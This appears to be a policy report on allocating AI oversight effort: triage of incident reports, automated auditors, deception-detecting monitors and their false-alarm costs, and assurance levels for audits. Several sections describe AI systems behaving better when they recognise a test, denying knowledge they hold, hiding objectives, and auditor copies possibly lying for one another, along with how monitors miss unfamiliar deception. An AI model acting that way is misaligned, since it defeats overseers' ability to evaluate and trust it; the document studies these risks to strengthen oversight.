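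The researchers compared four ways for a regulator to choose reports. It could take them in order of arrival, pick them at random, or pick those with the highest priority score, which rises with the possible damage and with how easily people run into the problem. The fourth way, the diversity policy, used the same score but also tried to cover many types of risk. The first two columns of figures are averages over 100 simulations, in the simulation's own units, and the last is their ratio.

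| Policy | Possible damage per report handled | Cost per report | Possible damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Handling the highest-priority reports addressed more than twice as much possible damage for the same effort as taking them in order, although the regulator got through fewer reports. Also selecting for diversity reduced that benefit by only about 5%, which seems a small loss for looking at more types of risk. But the simulated regulator knew the true damage from every report before opening it. A real one would have to guess from a few lines of text, so its advantage over handling reports in order would be smaller. A few reports of extreme damage also have a large effect on the averages.

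Cebrian and colleagues then let the regulator's choices affect later reporting. In their model, a group becomes more willing to report when the regulator handles more of its reports than it expected, and less willing when the regulator handles fewer. Suppose users expect the regulator to handle half of their reports but it handles only 20%, and their willingness to report changes each month by a tenth of the difference. Their willingness then falls by 3% a month, or about 31% in a year. If experts also expect half and the regulator handles 80% of their reports, their willingness grows by about 43% in a year.

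This matters because the groups report different problems. In the simulation, 30% of users' reports concerned privacy and 20% concerned bias, while experts never reported either. As users gave up reporting, the regulator would see fewer reports of these problems and might conclude that they were becoming rarer. Meanwhile, risks it had neglected gradually became more common again.

The researchers assumed this discouragement in their model, and nobody observed real users giving up. They also applied their policies to 152,296 toxic conversations with ChatGPT, and the priority policy again dealt with the highest-scoring cases first. But they calculated the possible damage from a program's toxicity scores, so this test shows that the sorting works on real text, not that it prevents harm. A regulator worried about discouraging users could handle a fixed share of their reports, chosen at random,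 and tell people what it did with those reports. It would then also notice if the types of problems users reported began to change.

### Automated audits and false alarms

The auditors in Arslan's simulation were AI models. When they had enough capacity, they caught about four in five biased decisions without human help. That is encouraging, but Arslan doesn't report how many of their flags were false alarms. A manager needs both figures, because a person has to deal with the false alarms.

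Automated auditors can reduce how much people have to read. If each label takes an expert ten minutes, the automatic labeller that Li and colleagues tested on coding sessions would cut the experts' work from 500 hours to about 150. But the computing can cost more than the investigators' time, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, and people still have to check the AI analysts' findings.

The lie-detection scores show how false alarms can use up the time saved. Suppose a developer has 10,000 records of AI agents at work, ten of which contain a serious deception. A person takes six minutes to read a record, so reading them all would take 1,000 hours, or almost seven staff-months. Settling an alarm takes 30 minutes because the reviewer has to check the logs behind the record and write down why it is or isn't a problem.

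A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99, which the probes had on familiar lies, could catch nine of the ten deceptions while flagging about 2.2% of the honest records. This assumes that the scores for honest and deceptive records follow bell curves of equal width. Only 4% of the monitor's roughly 230 alarms would be real. If 10% of the records were deceptive instead of 0.1%, over 80% of its alarms would be real. Even at the 0.1% rate, though, clearing the alarms would take 115 hours and save the team 885 hours.

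Now suppose the agents use a form of deception that is new to the monitor, and its AUROC falls to 0.67. To catch nine of the ten, it would have to flag about 75% of the honest records. Resolving those 7,450 alarms would take over 3,700 hours, nearly four times as long as reading everything. Even if the manager accepted catching only five of the ten, the alarms would take about 1,300 hours.

In practice, a manager would probably set a limit on alarms and never learn that the monitor had missed most of the new deceptions. The team should therefore spend some of the hours it saves reading a random sample of the records the monitor passed. With only ten deceptions in 10,000 records, a small sample would usually contain none, so the team should also plant some deceptive examples in styles the monitor has not seen and count how many the monitor flags.

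Independence is harder to arrange between machines than between people. Separate auditors in Arslan's simulation objected far more often than an agent checking itself, even though all were copies of the same model. But copies may share blind spots or even lie for one another, and the Hugging Face investigators couldn't dismiss this worry. Using another developer's model for part of the work would reduce the risk, though models trained on similar text may still share some blind spots.

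### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is the tendency of some models to behave differently when they detect a test. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. Detection alone does not undermine a test, but if a model also behaves better whenever it detects one, a clean result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

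The transcripts that Goyal and colleagues used contain a related change of behaviour. Researchers first used neutral questions to establish what several models believed about topics in biology, chemistry and hacking. When a user then stated a harmful purpose and asked only whether the model knew the answer, the model sometimes denied knowing it. The Mistral model did so in 697 transcripts and the Qwen model in 571. These models were reacting to the user's stated purpose, not necessarily to a test, but an evaluator who relied on such questions would have underestimated what they knew.

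Evaluation awareness does the most damage to low-effort tests that people repeat many times. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary uses. If it never recognises a test, 300 trials have a 95% chance of catching it. If it has an independent 50% chance of recognising each trial, and behaves well when it does, its rate of misbehaviour in the test falls to 0.5%. The evaluator can restore the 95% chance by running 600 trials, which takes little extra effort if the trials are automatic.

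But trials in a test that takes little staff time usually share a format, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise them all. If there is a 50% chance that the format lets the model recognise the test, 300 trials have only a 48% chance of catching the misbehaviour. Running 3,000 would raise this to 50%, but more trials could not raise it further, whereas in the allocation formula the chance of detection approaches 100% as staff time increases.

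A clean result also becomes much less reassuring. If an evaluator initially saw a 10% chance that the model misbehaves at this rate, 300 clean trials would lower it to about 0.5% without evaluation awareness, but only to 5.5% with it. The evaluator would do better to spend the time disguising the test. If a more realistic format cut the chance of recognition from 50% to 20%, the same 300 trials would catch the misbehaviour 76% of the time.

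Access to a model's internals may also help, since signs of recognition might appear there even when the answers look normal. In an exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data found an objective its trainers had hidden in it, while a team that could only send it questions did not. However, the poor results on unfamiliar lies suggest that a detector trained on one kind of concealment may miss another.

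### Matching the depth of an audit to the stakes

Deep access, realistic tests and long investigations take too much skilled time for an evaluator to use them everywhere. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify and what it could have missed. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can still miss | Cost |
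|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, by sending it queries, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff across the company | Problems outside the samples; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
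| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and the computing hardware, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't see. They might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests and confirming that it followed its release procedure. At AAL-4, auditors borrow from the verification of arms-control treaties and assume that the company may be trying hard to deceive them.

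Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A lower level makes sense where a mistaken audit would do less harm, and a higher one where the stakes are greater or the company has strong reasons to cut corners. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 was infeasible. They suggested that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

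An invented example shows how much staff time the levels could save. If an AAL-1 audit takes eight staff-months and an AAL-2 audit takes 36, auditing eight developers at AAL-2 would need 288 staff-months a year. Auditing the three most advanced at AAL-2 and the other five at AAL-1 would need 148, which 13 people could supply. The saving is worthwhile only if those three pose most of the danger. A less advanced developer with weak security might deserve a deeper audit than its models alone would justify.

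Recent investigations fit the levels only loosely. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had less time and access than a typical AAL-1 audit. METR's later study of Anthropic came closer to AAL-2, but it didn't examine whether the company's safety practices were sound. Publishing the level of each investigation would make such differences easier for outsiders to see.

The results from Goyal and colleagues suggest that a single scale of audit levels can misallocate resources. An auditor who moves up a level gets both more time and deeper access, but a fairness audit mostly needs more queries, while an audit for manipulation needs deeper access. For lie detection, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 might give the auditor the one hidden layer that makes most of the difference, and full access at AAL-3 might add little. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend specifying the combination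 of access, data and compute for each purpose. A regulator could still use the levels to describe how confident it wants to be, and decide separately what each check requires.

Audits also go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, checking major releases and incidents as they happen, and using automatic monitoring for behaviour that can change daily. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts they depend on changed. If a developer updated its model every month, a six-week test of one version would be out of date before it ended, but the same auditors' findings about who can stop a release might hold for a year.
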